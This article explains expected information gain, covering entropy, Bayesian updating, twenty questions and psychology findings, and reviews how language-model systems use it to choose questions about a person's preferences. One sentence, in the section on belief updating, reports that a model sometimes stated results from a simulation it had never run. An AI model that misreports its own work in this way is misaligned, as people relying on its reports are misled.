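# Expected information gain as a measure of the questions language models ask

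## What it means to score a question by expected information gain

Expected information gain (EIG) scores a question, before anyone has answered it, by how much the answer should reduce the questioner's uncertainty about something unknown. A statistician proposed it in the 1950s to compare scientific experiments, and psychologists later used it to study how people ask questions. Researchers now apply it to language models, the programs trained on text that run assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These assistants often begin a task with little information about the person they work for. They can guess what the person wants or ask, and some questions will yield more information than others.

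Suppose an assistant has to order dinner for a guest it knows nothing about, and every guest fits exactly one of four profiles. Guests with profile A eat anything, those with B dislike pork, those with C dislike dairy and those with D are allergic to nuts. The guest's profile is the *target*, the unknown that the questions should reveal, and each profile is a *hypothesis*, one possible value of the target. Judging by past orders, half of all guests are A, a quarter are B, an eighth are C and an eighth are D.

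### Beliefs and how answers change them

Those four fractions are the assistant's starting *belief*, which gives each hypothesis a probability based on the answers so far. Probability here means degree of belief. The guest has one definite profile, and the 1/2 on A describes how strongly the assistant's information supports A. Another assistant with different records could put 1/5 on A for the same guest without either having made a mistake.

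An answer changes the belief according to Bayes' rule:

P(hypothesis | answer) = P(hypothesis) × P(answer | hypothesis) / P(answer)

The vertical bar means "given". The factor P(answer | hypothesis) is the *answer model*, the probability of each possible answer if a given hypothesis is true. P(answer) is the overall probability of hearing that answer, averaged over the hypotheses. Real answers are noisier, but in the dinner example the profile fully determines the answer, so the answer model contains only ones and zeros. Applying Bayes' rule then means crossing out the profiles that the answer contradicts and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. If the guest says no to "Do you eat everything?", profile A is crossed out. The remaining probabilities sum to 1/2, so each one doubles, to 1/2 for B and 1/4 each for C and D.

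To justify this rule, *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for making language models ask informative questions, cites the axioms that Savage published in 1954. These imply that a rational agent should revise its beliefs in this way. The paper adds the condition that the starting probabilities must truly represent what the agent believes.

### Uncertainty in bits

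To say how much an answer reduces uncertainty one needs a number for uncertainty. The usual choice is *entropy*, from Shannon's work on communication in 1948:

H = sum over hypotheses of p × log₂(1/p)

The term log₂(1/p) grows as a hypothesis becomes less probable. It is 1 for a probability of 1/2, 2 for 1/4 and 3 for 1/8, and one can read it as the surprise of finding out that this hypothesis is the true one. Entropy is the average surprise. For the four profiles it comes to

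1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

A bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If the four profiles were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits, the most that four hypotheses allow. It would be 0 if the assistant already knew the profile. The entropy of the assistant's actual belief is a little below the maximum because A is a fairly good guess.

### The gain from one question

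EIG is the entropy of the belief now, minus the entropy that should remain on average once the answer is in:

EIG = H(target) − sum over answers of P(answer) × H(target | answer)

The question "Do you eat everything?" amounts to asking whether the guest is A. The guest says yes with probability 1/2, which leaves no uncertainty. The guest says no with probability 1/2, and the belief becomes 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 over B, C and D, which has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 bits, so the expected information gain is 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit.

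"Are you allergic to nuts?" asks whether the guest is D. A yes again leaves nothing unknown, but it comes only one time in eight. A no leaves A, B and C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and an entropy of 1.38 bits. The average remaining entropy is 7/8 × 1.38 = 1.21 bits, and the gain is 0.54. (An error about nuts would also be the costliest one to make, but bits do not measure cost.)

| Question | Profiles that say yes | Chance of yes | Entropy after yes | Entropy after no | EIG |
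|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you eat everything? | A | 1/2 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Is there a food you dislike? | B, C | 3/8 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Do you dislike pork? | B | 1/4 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Are you allergic to nuts? | D | 1/8 | 0 | 1.38 | 0.54 |

The question about disliked foods divides the profiles two against two, but it scores slightly lower than guessing A directly. An even split of the probability matters more than an even split of the list. Ruggeri and Feufel (2015), in *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task*, describe the same effect in terms from developmental psychology. A "hypothesis-scanning" question tests a single candidate ("Is it a dog?"), and a "constraint-seeking" question tests a feature that several candidates share ("Does it fly?"). Constraint-seeking questions usually gain more information. But when one candidate has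 a 50% chance of being right, guessing it directly can gain more than asking about a feature that splits the candidates evenly by number but unevenly by probability.

Suppose the assistant continues until it knows the profile, asking about A, then B, then C. Half the time it stops after one question and a quarter of the time after two. In the remaining quarter it needs three, since a no to C leaves only D. The average is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.75 questions, the same number as the entropy. The two match because each question asks about a profile that holds exactly half of the remaining probability, and so gains 1 bit. Asking in the order D, C, B takes 2.625 questions on average. When the remaining probability can't be halved at every step, even the best order takes slightly more questions on average than the entropy. For example, three equally likely profiles have an entropy of 1.58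 bits and need 1.67 questions on average.

### The same score computed from the answers

There is another way to write EIG, and it is often easier to work with:

EIG = H(answer) − sum over hypotheses of P(hypothesis) × H(answer | hypothesis)

H(answer) is the *predictive entropy*, the uncertainty about which answer will come. The score is this entropy minus the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the target were known. In the dinner example the profile determines the answer, so no uncertainty would remain and the score is just the predictive entropy. The nut question, with a yes at 1/8 and a no at 7/8, scores 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19 = 0.54 bits, the same figure as the earlier calculation that used two revised beliefs.

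The two formulas agree for every question, and the reason is Bayes' rule itself. Divide both sides of the rule by P(hypothesis):

P(hypothesis | answer) / P(hypothesis) = P(answer | hypothesis) / P(answer)

We take the base-2 logarithm of both sides, then average over all pairs of a hypothesis and an answer, weighting each pair by its joint probability. On the left, the average of −log₂ P(hypothesis) is the entropy of the target, and the average of −log₂ P(hypothesis | answer) is the entropy expected to remain in the target after the answer. Their difference is the expected drop in uncertainty about the target. The right side becomes the expected drop in uncertainty about the answer from learning the target. The two sides are equal for every pair, so their averages are equal too. Information theorists call this shared average the *mutual information* between target and answer.

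The subtracted term matters when answers can vary for reasons unrelated to the target. Suppose the assistant asks the guest "Did you sleep well?" and has no idea what the guest will say, so the predictive entropy is one bit. Knowing the guest's profile would not help predict the answer, so the subtracted term is also one bit and the gain is zero. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with made-up but plausible values for a questioner trying to identify a famous man born in the twentieth century. "Is this person European?" has a predictive entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain for someone who knew the man's identity, leaving a gain of 0.80. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal over death metal has a predictive entropy almost as high, at 0.89 bits, but a gain of only 0.01. "Was this person born in the 19th century?" has a gain of about zero for a different reason, since its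 answer follows from what the questioner has already learned.

### The one-bit limit and the game of twenty questions

A yes/no question can never have an EIG above 1 bit. In the answer-side formula, the score is the predictive entropy minus a term that cannot be negative, and the entropy of two possible answers is at most 1 bit, which it reaches when each has probability 1/2. Any scheme of yes/no questions therefore needs at least 1.75 questions on average to identify the guest's profile, because there are 1.75 bits to remove and each question removes at most 1 bit in expectation.

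The limit on a question's expected information gain depends on how many answers are possible. With three possible answers, it rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* describes a game with 14 hypotheses in which a child's question could be answered "yes", "no" or "some". The best strategy finished in three questions, with an average gain of 1.257 bits per question.

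The yes/no limit also makes twenty questions, a parlour game played since at least the 1780s, convenient for research. The answerer silently picks something, and the questioner tries to name it after asking up to twenty questions, which the answerer must answer truthfully with yes or no. If every question halves the remaining possibilities, twenty questions can separate 2²⁰ objects, a little over a million. The halves need not correspond to any sensible category. A Polish television version reportedly ended after two mathematicians started asking where the word fell in the alphabet.

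In the laboratory version that Ruggeri and Feufel used, the participant sees a fixed set of 20 labelled cards, a computer picks one at random, and the experimenter crosses out cards as the answers eliminate them. This removes nearly everything that makes EIG hard to compute. The list of hypotheses is complete, all are equally likely at the start, and the answers leave little room for dispute, so a question can be scored by counting cards. In their worked example, "Can this animal fly?" divides 15 animals into 5 that fly and 10 that do not. The entropy starts at log₂ 15 = 3.91 bits and falls to 2.32 if the answer is yes (probability 1/3) or 3.32 if it is no (probability 2/3). The expected gain is 0.918 bits (they print 0.93 because they rounded intermediate values), and a yes-or-no question can gain at most 1 bit.

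So an experimenter can grade each question on a fixed scale and check whether the questioner found the object and how quickly. Ruggeri and Feufel defend the game as a compromise between tractability and realism, and compare it to a physician ruling out lethal conditions one by one. The comparison seems fair in that both narrow down possibilities, but less fair otherwise, because a doctor has no printed list of equally likely diseases. Questions about what a person wants differ from the game in the same way. Still, the game needs only text, so it was easy to adapt from children to language models.

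### Expected and realised gain

EIG is the average drop in entropy over the possible answers, calculated before the question is answered. The *realised information gain* is the drop in entropy from the actual answer, and it can be far from the average. The nut question has an EIG of 0.54 bits. If the guest says yes, the entropy falls from 1.75 bits to zero, a realised gain of 1.75 bits, which is possible because the one-bit limit applies to the average and not to a single answer. If the guest says no, as seven guests in eight would, the realised gain is only 0.37 bits.

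Realised gain can also be negative. Suppose a friend of the guest has told the assistant that the guest eats anything, and the assistant now puts 9/10 on A and 1/30 on each of the other profiles. The entropy is 0.63 bits. The assistant asks "Do you eat everything?", and the guest says no. Profiles B, C and D are now equally likely and the entropy is 1.58 bits, so the answer has raised uncertainty by 0.96 bits. This is not an error, because the assistant was fairly sure of something false and is now unsure among three options, one of which is true. Before the answer, the question had an EIG of 0.47 bits, because a yes, which would have lowered the entropy, was nine times as likely as a no.

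Some psychologists have counted this as a defect of the measure. Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, a comparison of several ways to score questions, cites the objection of Evans and Over that an answer which changes someone's beliefs can hardly have negative usefulness. Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance avoids this problem because it measures how far the new belief has moved from the old one, whether entropy rose or fell, and is never negative. The guest's surprising no scores 3.32 bits on that measure, and a yes would have scored 0.15. Averaged over the two answers, KL distance comes to 0.47 bits, exactly the EIG. Because the averages match, Nelson treats the two measures as equivalent for scoring questions, although they disagree about particular answers. The match also shows that EIG can never be negative, so the assistant cannot expect in advance that a question will leave it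 less certain, even though a particular answer may do so.

The laboratory version of twenty questions doesn't show any of this, because its hypotheses start equally likely and each answer only rules some of them out, so entropy can never rise. An answer can have a negative gain when some hypotheses start out more likely than others, as is usually the case with beliefs about people.

### From experiments to questions

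The score comes from Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), which applies Shannon's measure to what a scientist knows about an unknown quantity before and after an experiment. The score depends on the scientist's prior, the probabilities they held beforehand, so the same experiment can be informative for one scientist but not for another. Lindley intended it for situations where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". That restriction still applied when later researchers used the score for questions, even though an assistant may ask questions in order to make a decision, such as what to order for dinner.

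The field that grew out of this is Bayesian experimental design. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues review its methods in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023). An experimenter has a quantity to learn about, some controllable settings (the design), and a model of the outcomes to expect under each hypothesis, and picks the design with the highest EIG. In the dinner problem, the design is the question and the outcome is the answer. The review emphasizes adaptive design, where each experiment depends on the results so far. The experimenter computes the EIG of the available designs, runs the best one, revises the belief by Bayes' rule, and repeats. They consider this usually more effective than fixing all the designs in advance. It also suits conversation, because the assistant has no reason to ask about pork once it has learned that the guest eats everything.

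Rainforth and colleagues describe the uptake of these methods as comparatively modest. They attribute this to a shortage of expertise in the fields that could use them, long-standing disputes over Bayesian statistics, late regulatory guidance (the US drug regulator published its guidance on adaptive trials only in 2019) and, above all, the amount of computation required. They also acknowledge that the method works only as well as its model matches the process that generates the data, a limit that faster computers would not remove. When no accurate model is available, they write, rules of thumb may do better. The field is still active, and *TestBED* (2026), an open-source toolkit for such designs, cites applications from drug development to the detection of nuclear spins.

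Psychologists have used expected information gain to explain how people choose evidence. In Wason's selection task, a reasoning puzzle from the 1960s, participants see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 3. They must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. The logically correct choice is A and 3, because only those cards could break the rule. Usually no more than 10% of participants choose exactly those two, and most turn over the 2. In 1994 Oaksford and Chater proposed that people were choosing the cards with the highest expected information gain. If As and 2s are rare, this score ranks the cards A, 2, 3, K, which matches their order of popularity across studies with about a thousand participants. On this account, people's choices were a reasonable way to look for evidence, although they had looked like a failure of logic. The proposal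 led to a long debate, and Nelson showed that several rival scores rank the cards in the same order, so results from this task alone cannot show which score people follow.

He ran an experiment to distinguish some of them. Students met an imaginary planet with two equally common kinds of creature, gloms and fizos, and ranked four questions by how useful each would be for telling which kind a new creature was. Among the 148 usable responses, 32% matched the order by information gain exactly and 27% matched the order shared by two other measures. None matched "diagnosticity", a score built on likelihood ratios that many earlier studies had relied on. This is good evidence against diagnosticity, but only mild evidence for information gain over its closer alternatives. *Active inference in concept learning* (Nelson, Tenenbaum and Movellan, 2001) had already used EIG to explore how people seek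 information while learning a concept. Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis (2019) reviewed the area in *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry*. They judged the idea that people plan their inquiries much as a good scientist plans experiments to be perhaps the most successful and influential account available, but thought its wide use called for a critical evaluation. Newer experiments have kept the framework but used less restricted settings. One example is *Spot the spy*, an online game for studying how people ask questions outside the laboratory.

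### Judging a question and choosing one

Most of the psychological work uses EIG to judge questions that someone else has asked, and the questioner need not have computed anything. In *Why is Toma late to school again?*, Ruggeri, Sim and Xu gave five-year-olds storybooks about a boy who is late for school and varied how often each reason for his lateness occurred. They found that the children could pick out the more informative of two given questions. The experimenters, not the children, calculated EIG, using a belief that the story had fixed in advance.

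A judge should score a question by its expected gain rather than its realised gain, because the realised gain depends partly on luck. An assistant that asks the nut question first and happens to meet an allergic guest learns the whole profile in one step, but it still asked the question with the lowest expected gain in the table.

A questioner can also use EIG to choose the next question, but this is more demanding because it requires a belief, an answer model and a list of candidate questions during the conversation. The realised gain can't guide the choice because, as Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, nobody can know it until the person has answered. Handa and colleagues built a system that uses EIG to learn which news articles a person would like to read. Its questions compare two sorts of article. A statistical model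 picks the comparison with the highest EIG, and a language model puts it into ordinary English. Choudhury and colleagues instead have the language model propose the candidates, then estimate the EIG of each and ask the best one. Either way, the chosen question is only the best of the candidates. If the assistant's list contained only the pork question and the nut question, it would ask about pork, with an expected gain of 0.81 bits, and miss a better question that wasn't on the list.

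Using EIG both to choose questions and to score them risks circularity. A system that picks its questions by EIG will score well with a judge who computes EIG from the same belief and answer model, even if both are badly wrong about the person. The choice of questions therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on that calculation. In a guessing game, the check can be whether the questioner named the hidden object. Handa and colleagues gave each participant 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles, had them choose one from each pair, and counted how many of those choices the system had predicted.

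## Representing what is not yet known about a person

The dinner example began with four profiles and a probability for each. Nobody has such a list for a real guest, or for a stranger who wants help choosing news articles or investments. Before a system can compute EIG, its designer has to choose the target, its possible values and the probability of each. Bits measure uncertainty about the chosen target, so the same question can gain a full bit for one target and nothing for another.

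### A list of candidates

The simplest target is an item on a fixed list, as in twenty questions. Gaining one bit is then equivalent to halving a set of equally likely candidates. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), which trains language models to imitate a program that computes EIG explicitly, uses lists for two of its three tasks. In one, the target is a secret word and the hypotheses are the whole vocabulary. In the other, the target is the behaviour of a logic circuit and the hypotheses are all the behaviours that the available gates could produce. The program can go through every item on either list, so it can compute EIG exactly.

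Preferences are hard to represent as a list of possible profiles, each with a probability. A person can dislike pork slightly or intensely, and even ten yes/no traits combine into 1,024 profiles. Any profile missing from the list has a probability of zero, and no answer can raise it.

### Weights on features

For its third task, recommending films, the same program describes a person by eight weights, each measuring how much one feature of a film counts in that person's choices. A weight can take any value in a range, so the belief about it is a probability curve rather than a list of probabilities. If the curve is a bell curve, gaining one bit of information about the weight halves the curve's standard deviation.

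OPEN, a news recommender built by Handa and colleagues, is an early system of this kind that uses a language model to talk to people. GPT-4 first reads a short description of the domain, proposes ten features (such as whether an article discusses science) and ranks them by importance. A separate Bayesian model then keeps a probability distribution over the weights the person gives these features. Each weight starts with a bell curve centred on zero, since the person might like or dislike the feature, and the curve is wider for features that GPT-4 ranked higher. To make the calculation manageable, the system represents the distribution by a sample of "personas", each a complete set of ten weights.

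Each of the two options in a question combines two of the ten features, which makes 45 possible options and 990 different comparisons. The answer model is the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of choices between pairs:

P(person chooses a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(a) − U(b)))

U(a) is the sum of the person's weights for the features in option a. If the sums for a and b are equal, the person chooses a with probability 1/2. If a's sum is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88. Suppose the belief contained two equally probable personas, one favouring a by 2 and the other favouring b by 2. The predictive entropy would be 1 bit, but someone who knew which persona was right would still have 0.53 bits of uncertainty, because people do not always choose what they generally prefer. The EIG of the comparison would be the difference, 0.47 bits.

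GPT-4 phrases the comparison with the highest EIG and makes up example articles to show beside the options. After the person chooses, the system reweights each persona by how probable the choice was under that persona, fits new bell curves to the reweighted personas, and draws new personas from those curves. When the choice is between two real articles, GPT-4 rates both on the ten features, and the Bayesian model uses those ratings to predict which one the person will choose.

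Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on 255 people recruited online, in six groups of 39 to 48. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then made the 15 choices between articles. The groups differed in how the system chose its questions and in whether the Bayesian model or GPT-4 made the predictions. The outcome measure was the improvement in accuracy from before the first answer, added up over the conversation, so early improvements counted for more.

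When the Bayesian model made the predictions, comparisons chosen by EIG led to better predictions than comparisons GPT-4 wrote without it, although GPT-4 had the same ten features. The Bayesian model also predicted better than GPT-4 did from the same kind of EIG-chosen questions. The explicit belief therefore helped both in choosing questions and in using the answers. Wording also mattered, since people who had to interpret the raw lists of features themselves specified their preferences significantly less well. Each group had only about 40 people and the study covered a single domain, so the order of the methods is probably more reliable than the size of any difference.

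When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than comparisons of either kind, which suggests that the weights leave something out. The full OPEN system still did better, but its Bayesian model can't use an answer in the person's own words or learn about a feature beyond its ten. Because it adds up the features separately, it also can't represent someone who reads about politics only when the news is local.

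### Several kinds of question on one scale

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extends OPEN to a wider range of questions. Its system recommends one of 75 investment portfolios. It keeps 200 sets of weights on dimensions such as risk tolerance, much like OPEN's personas. Each set ranks the portfolios by preference, and GUIDE computes the entropy over those rankings rather than over the weights, so two sets that produce the same ranking count as one hypothesis. This is closer to what a recommendation depends on, though a question that only settles which portfolio is worst and which is second worst is still credited with information gain.

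Every answer changes the probabilities of the same 200 sets of weights, so GUIDE can compare different kinds of questions by how much each should reduce this entropy on average. It can ask the investor to choose between two portfolios, to say which of two dimensions matters more, or to confirm a rule such as a ceiling on risk. A hard rule excludes portfolios that break it, while a soft rule only counts against them. Rules fill part of the gap in OPEN's representation, because a weight can't express "never" very well. GUIDE can also interpret free text and add a dimension when the investor raises a concern that the current dimensions don't cover.

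Tiwari and colleagues multiply the raw score by several corrections before using it to choose questions, because they found that it can favour kinds of question whose predicted gains are large but seldom realised. One correction is a track record for each kind of question, which starts at 1 and halves whenever a question of that kind fails to reduce the entropy. The use of this correction suggests that the belief or the answer model is wrong, since if both were right, expected and realised gains would match in the long run and the correction would have little effect.

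The evaluation used five simulated investors, each run 50 times for 15 turns. It measured regret, the difference in value to the investor between the best portfolio and the recommended one. The table gives the averages for OPEN and three versions of GUIDE, all of which begin with beliefs taken from a survey of investors.

| System | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
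| GUIDE, comparisons only, fixed dimensions | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.081 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only, can add dimensions | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| GUIDE, all kinds of question | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

GUIDE improved most from being able to add dimensions, which gave it a better target. More kinds of question helped slightly up to turn 5 and hurt after that. Tiwari and colleagues think that late in the conversation an unusual question could have a high EIG but disturb a belief that already fitted well. The survey data made almost no difference without the ability to add dimensions (a version with neither had a regret of 0.442 at the first turn). Tiwari and colleagues did not test added dimensions without the survey data.

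The comparison with OPEN is harder to interpret. GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the reimplementation of OPEN ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, so some of the difference may come from the language models. Another language model played the investors, and their hidden preferences were weighted sums, as GUIDE assumes. Real investors' preferences may not take that form.

### A profile in words

A language model can also use a paragraph describing the person as the target, which none of the older methods could do. For example, "Avoids meat at home but eats it when travelling, and would rather have something plain" contains a condition and an exception that would be awkward to express as weights. When the target is a paragraph, the hypotheses are a sample of paragraphs written by a model, each with a probability.

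A bit still means halving the possibilities, but the possibilities are now pieces of text, and their number depends on how the system sampled them. Suppose the system generates three paragraphs and gives each a probability of 1/3, but two of them describe the same person in different words. The entropy is 1.58 bits, but questions about the person could resolve only 0.92 bits of it. The repeated description also gets a probability of 2/3 just because the system generated it twice. Grouping paragraphs by meaning would remove the extra entropy, but that description would keep its probability of 2/3 unless the system also revised the probabilities.

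Paragraphs also leave out most facts about a person. If a paragraph is about meat and plain food, the language model has to fill in how the person would answer a question about nuts, using its assumptions about similar people. The EIG of the nut question then depends on those assumptions as much as on the paragraphs.

### Replies grouped by meaning

A system can treat the reply it ought to give as the unknown, without describing the person. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, send the same request to five different language models and group the replies by meaning. The replies should be similar if the request is precise and vary if it is vague, like "Give me some gift ideas". The entropy over the groups is 0 if all five replies agree, 0.72 bits if one differs from the rest, and 2.32 bits if no two agree. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0, 0.50 and 1.61.) They set the threshold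 for asking a question just low enough for one differing reply to reach it.

To decide what to ask, a language model writes three candidate questions and one imagined answer to each. The five models reply again with this extra information, and the method selects the question that reduces entropy the most. The reduction is the realised gain from a single imagined answer, so the method can select a poor question because its imagined answer happened to be revealing.

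The procedure can take up to 25 model calls per request, so Yang and colleagues use it only to produce about 10,000 training examples for a small model, which then decides in one step whether to ask and what. Even in this rough form, the entropy score helped the small model choose what to ask. On one test set, 55% of its questions addressed the right missing information, against 43% for a version trained on questions chosen without the score. That version was nearly as accurate in deciding whether to ask (78% against 80%). On two other test sets, the gap in the choice of question was wider.

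In CLAIM, a bit measures agreement among models, and the calculation no longer involves the person. If all five models assume that a dinner guest eats meat, the entropy is zero and gives the system no reason to ask. Entropy can also be high when nothing is missing, as when five models answer a request for a poem with quite different poems. As a safeguard, another model separately judges whether the request is complete. The two methods disagreed on 52% of the training examples, and a further model call settled those cases.

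Sampling one model five times seems to miss much of the uncertainty, though it would be cheaper than using five different models. On a benchmark where 88% of requests need clarification, repeated sampling from a single model flagged 34% and the five different models flagged 73%. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a model with a strong prior assumption can keep giving similar replies even when its sampling is made more random.

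### Whether language models revise beliefs consistently

OPEN and GUIDE keep the belief in a program separate from the language model. It would be simpler to prompt the model for the probability of each hypothesis and repeat this after every answer, but the resulting beliefs are often too confident and can conflict with the person's earlier answers or with each other.

Errors in how a model updates its beliefs can distort EIG. Suppose a model assigns probability 1/2 to each of two profiles, and the candidate question is "Did you sleep well?", which has nothing to do with either. The model then assigns 9/10 to the first profile whether the simulated answer is yes or no. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the question appears to gain 0.53 bits. Bayesian updating rules out this mistake because the revised beliefs, averaged over the possible answers, must equal the prior belief.

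Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a version of this requirement called the martingale property. In one experiment, they showed language models 50 tosses of a biased coin and had each model continue the sequence many times. A model receives no new evidence while it invents tosses, so its average prediction should be the same for the last invented toss as for the first. Over 25 invented tosses, most of the models stayed within the range expected of an exact Bayesian model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, the models deviated more often.

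A harder experiment replaced the coin with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and every model except GPT-3.5 failed clearly, even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed when the data were short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty shrank at the proper rate as data accumulated. GPT-3.5 was overconfident after a few observations, and its uncertainty then fell too slowly. The researchers concluded that the models were not doing Bayesian updating, and described the drift as a kind of hallucination in which a model changes its predictions by querying itself.

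These tasks were deliberately artificial. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) adds that researchers who see only sampled outputs can't easily tell a change in the model's belief from an artefact of sampling, so it uses the model's own probabilities. The models Falck and colleagues used also answered directly, without first writing out long reasoning as newer models can.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) checked whether the probabilities a model states are compatible with each other. A model that bet according to probabilities of 0.6 for an event and 0.5 for its opposite would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1. This guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book. When they asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, most combinations of model and probability rule failed in over half the cases. When they asked within one conversation, Gemini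 2.5 Pro failed in 3 of the 30 cases and Gemma 4 31B in one. A system that asks about each hypothesis in a separate call is therefore working under the condition that produced more failures.

They then tested updating in two settings. The first was twenty questions with 40 animals as targets. They compared the model's belief with the one implied by its own probabilities for each answer. The second was an invented world of eight protein types and six possible experiments. The model received the exact starting probabilities and the rules linking proteins to results, so they could compare its belief with the correct one. Without reasoning, all five models' beliefs drifted far from the reference after a few answers. By the end of both tasks, the models assigned the true hypothesis on average over 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian choosing its own questions would have.

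The three models that offered reasoning were almost exact in the simpler protein worlds when it was switched on, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian's performance throughout. In the game of twenty questions, it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In harder worlds, where no formula gives the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but sometimes reported results from one it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct belief.

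They conclude that much of the external machinery in systems like BED-LLM, including its filtering of hypotheses, may no longer be necessary. This seems plausible for the arithmetic but is less clear for beliefs about people, because nobody can give the model the rules that link a person's preferences to their answers, as the experimenters did with the proteins. Twenty questions is the closer comparison, but that test only checked whether a model agreed with its own probabilities. A model could pass it while being consistently wrong about what hikers like to eat. The amount of computation is another obstacle. Computing EIG from revised beliefs requires a separate update for every possible answer to every candidate question, and the reasoning models often used thousands of tokens rechecking a single update.

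### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Even perfect updating only redistributes probability among the hypotheses the system has. Suppose one guest in five is vegetarian on principle, a profile (E) missing from the dinner assistant's list, and the other four profiles keep their relative proportions. This guest doesn't eat everything, but dislikes no food, including meat, and has no allergy, so they would answer no to all four original questions. The table compares the scores the assistant computes with those it would compute if its list included E.

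| Question | EIG with A to D | EIG with A to E |
|---|---|---|
| Do you eat everything? | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Is there a food you dislike? | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Do you dislike pork? | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Are you allergic to nuts? | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Are you vegetarian? | 0 | 0.72 |

Every score is wrong, though most are off by less than a tenth of a bit. The question that would identify the vegetarian scores zero, because every profile on the assistant's list predicts that the answer will be no.

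The error grows as the conversation continues. The assistant asks about A, B and C, hears no each time, and becomes certain that the guest is D. Its entropy has fallen from 1.75 bits to zero, which looks like complete success. It then orders a chicken dish without nuts. Asking about the allergy would have exposed the mistake, but the assistant is already sure that the answer is yes, so that question has an EIG of zero too.

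*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) proves that asking more questions need not help, using a case with two experiments. The first takes a noisy measurement of a quantity in the current theory, so its EIG is always above zero. The second would reveal a mechanism that the theory omits, but according to the theory it carries no information about that quantity, so its EIG is zero. A system that always picks the experiment with the highest EIG therefore repeats the first one forever and never discovers the missing mechanism. In simulations where the model was too simple to fit the curve that generated the data, *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) found that methods that gave informativeness much more weight than representativeness did worse than picking data points at random.

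One remedy is to revise the list during the conversation, as GUIDE does when it adds a dimension. For the game of twenty questions, Filbry and colleagues dropped animals from the list and added others after every answer, and accepted that this departs from strict Bayesian updating. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* goes further and rewards an experiment for distinguishing a proposed change to the theory from everything the current theory could explain.

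An easier safeguard is to add a hypothesis for "none of these". It needs an answer model, and there is no obvious way to predict what a guest who fits no profile would say about pork. One crude option is to treat every answer as a coin toss. If the assistant starts with 1/5 on "none of these", then after three noes it has 4/5 on the nut allergy and still 1/5 on "none of these". The nut question now has an EIG of 0.27 bits instead of zero, so the assistant has a reason to ask it. When the vegetarian says no again, the assistant learns that its list was incomplete, though it still has to find out what the guest eats.

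## Predicting the answers and computing the score

Adding "none of these" to the dinner assistant's list meant also predicting the answers of a guest who fits none of the four profiles. Answers from guests who fit a profile were easy to predict, because the answer model assumed that those guests always answer correctly. Real people sometimes misread questions or take a word differently from how the assistant meant it, and their answers then reveal less.

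### Unreliable and irrelevant answers

Suppose one guest in ten answers "Do you eat everything?" wrongly, whatever their profile. A guest with profile A now says yes with probability 0.9, and any other guest says yes with probability 0.1. Half of all guests have profile A, so the overall chance of a yes is still 1/2 and the predictive entropy is still 1 bit. But someone who already knew the profile would have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the answer, the entropy of a 90/10 split. The EIG falls from 1 bit to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

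An unreliable answer no longer settles whether the guest is A. The probability that the guest is A is 0.9 after a yes and 0.1 after a no.

If guests made errors at the same rate on every yes/no question, the assistant could ignore the errors when choosing what to ask. The subtracted term would always be 0.47, so the question with the highest predictive entropy would also have the highest EIG. The errors affect the choice when some questions are less reliable than others. "Everything" is a vague word, since it may or may not include oysters, while "pork" is clear. If all guests answer the pork question correctly, its EIG is 0.81 bits, which makes it the better question. An assistant that compared only predictive entropies would still ask the vague question, because its predictive entropy is 1 bit and the pork question's is 0.81.

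An irrelevant question, like the earlier one about sleep, is an extreme case. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a system that is meant to learn a person's taste in films and could ask about ice cream. People's favourite flavours vary widely, so the predictive entropy is very high, but knowing someone's taste in films doesn't help to predict their favourite flavour, so the EIG is zero.

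They list five earlier methods for language models that treat each answer as certain once the target is known, and so in effect choose questions by predictive entropy alone. This assumption is roughly right when the target is an animal and the question is whether it has feathers. A system that applies it to the ice cream question has to assign one flavour to each film profile. If the flavours are evenly spread, the question appears to distinguish the profiles very well.

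### How BED-LLM chooses a question

BED-LLM takes both the belief and the answer model from an ordinary language model, with no further training. At each turn of twenty questions, it first prompts the model for a varied list of candidates that fit the answers so far. It samples this list at a higher temperature than usual, which makes less probable words come up more often.

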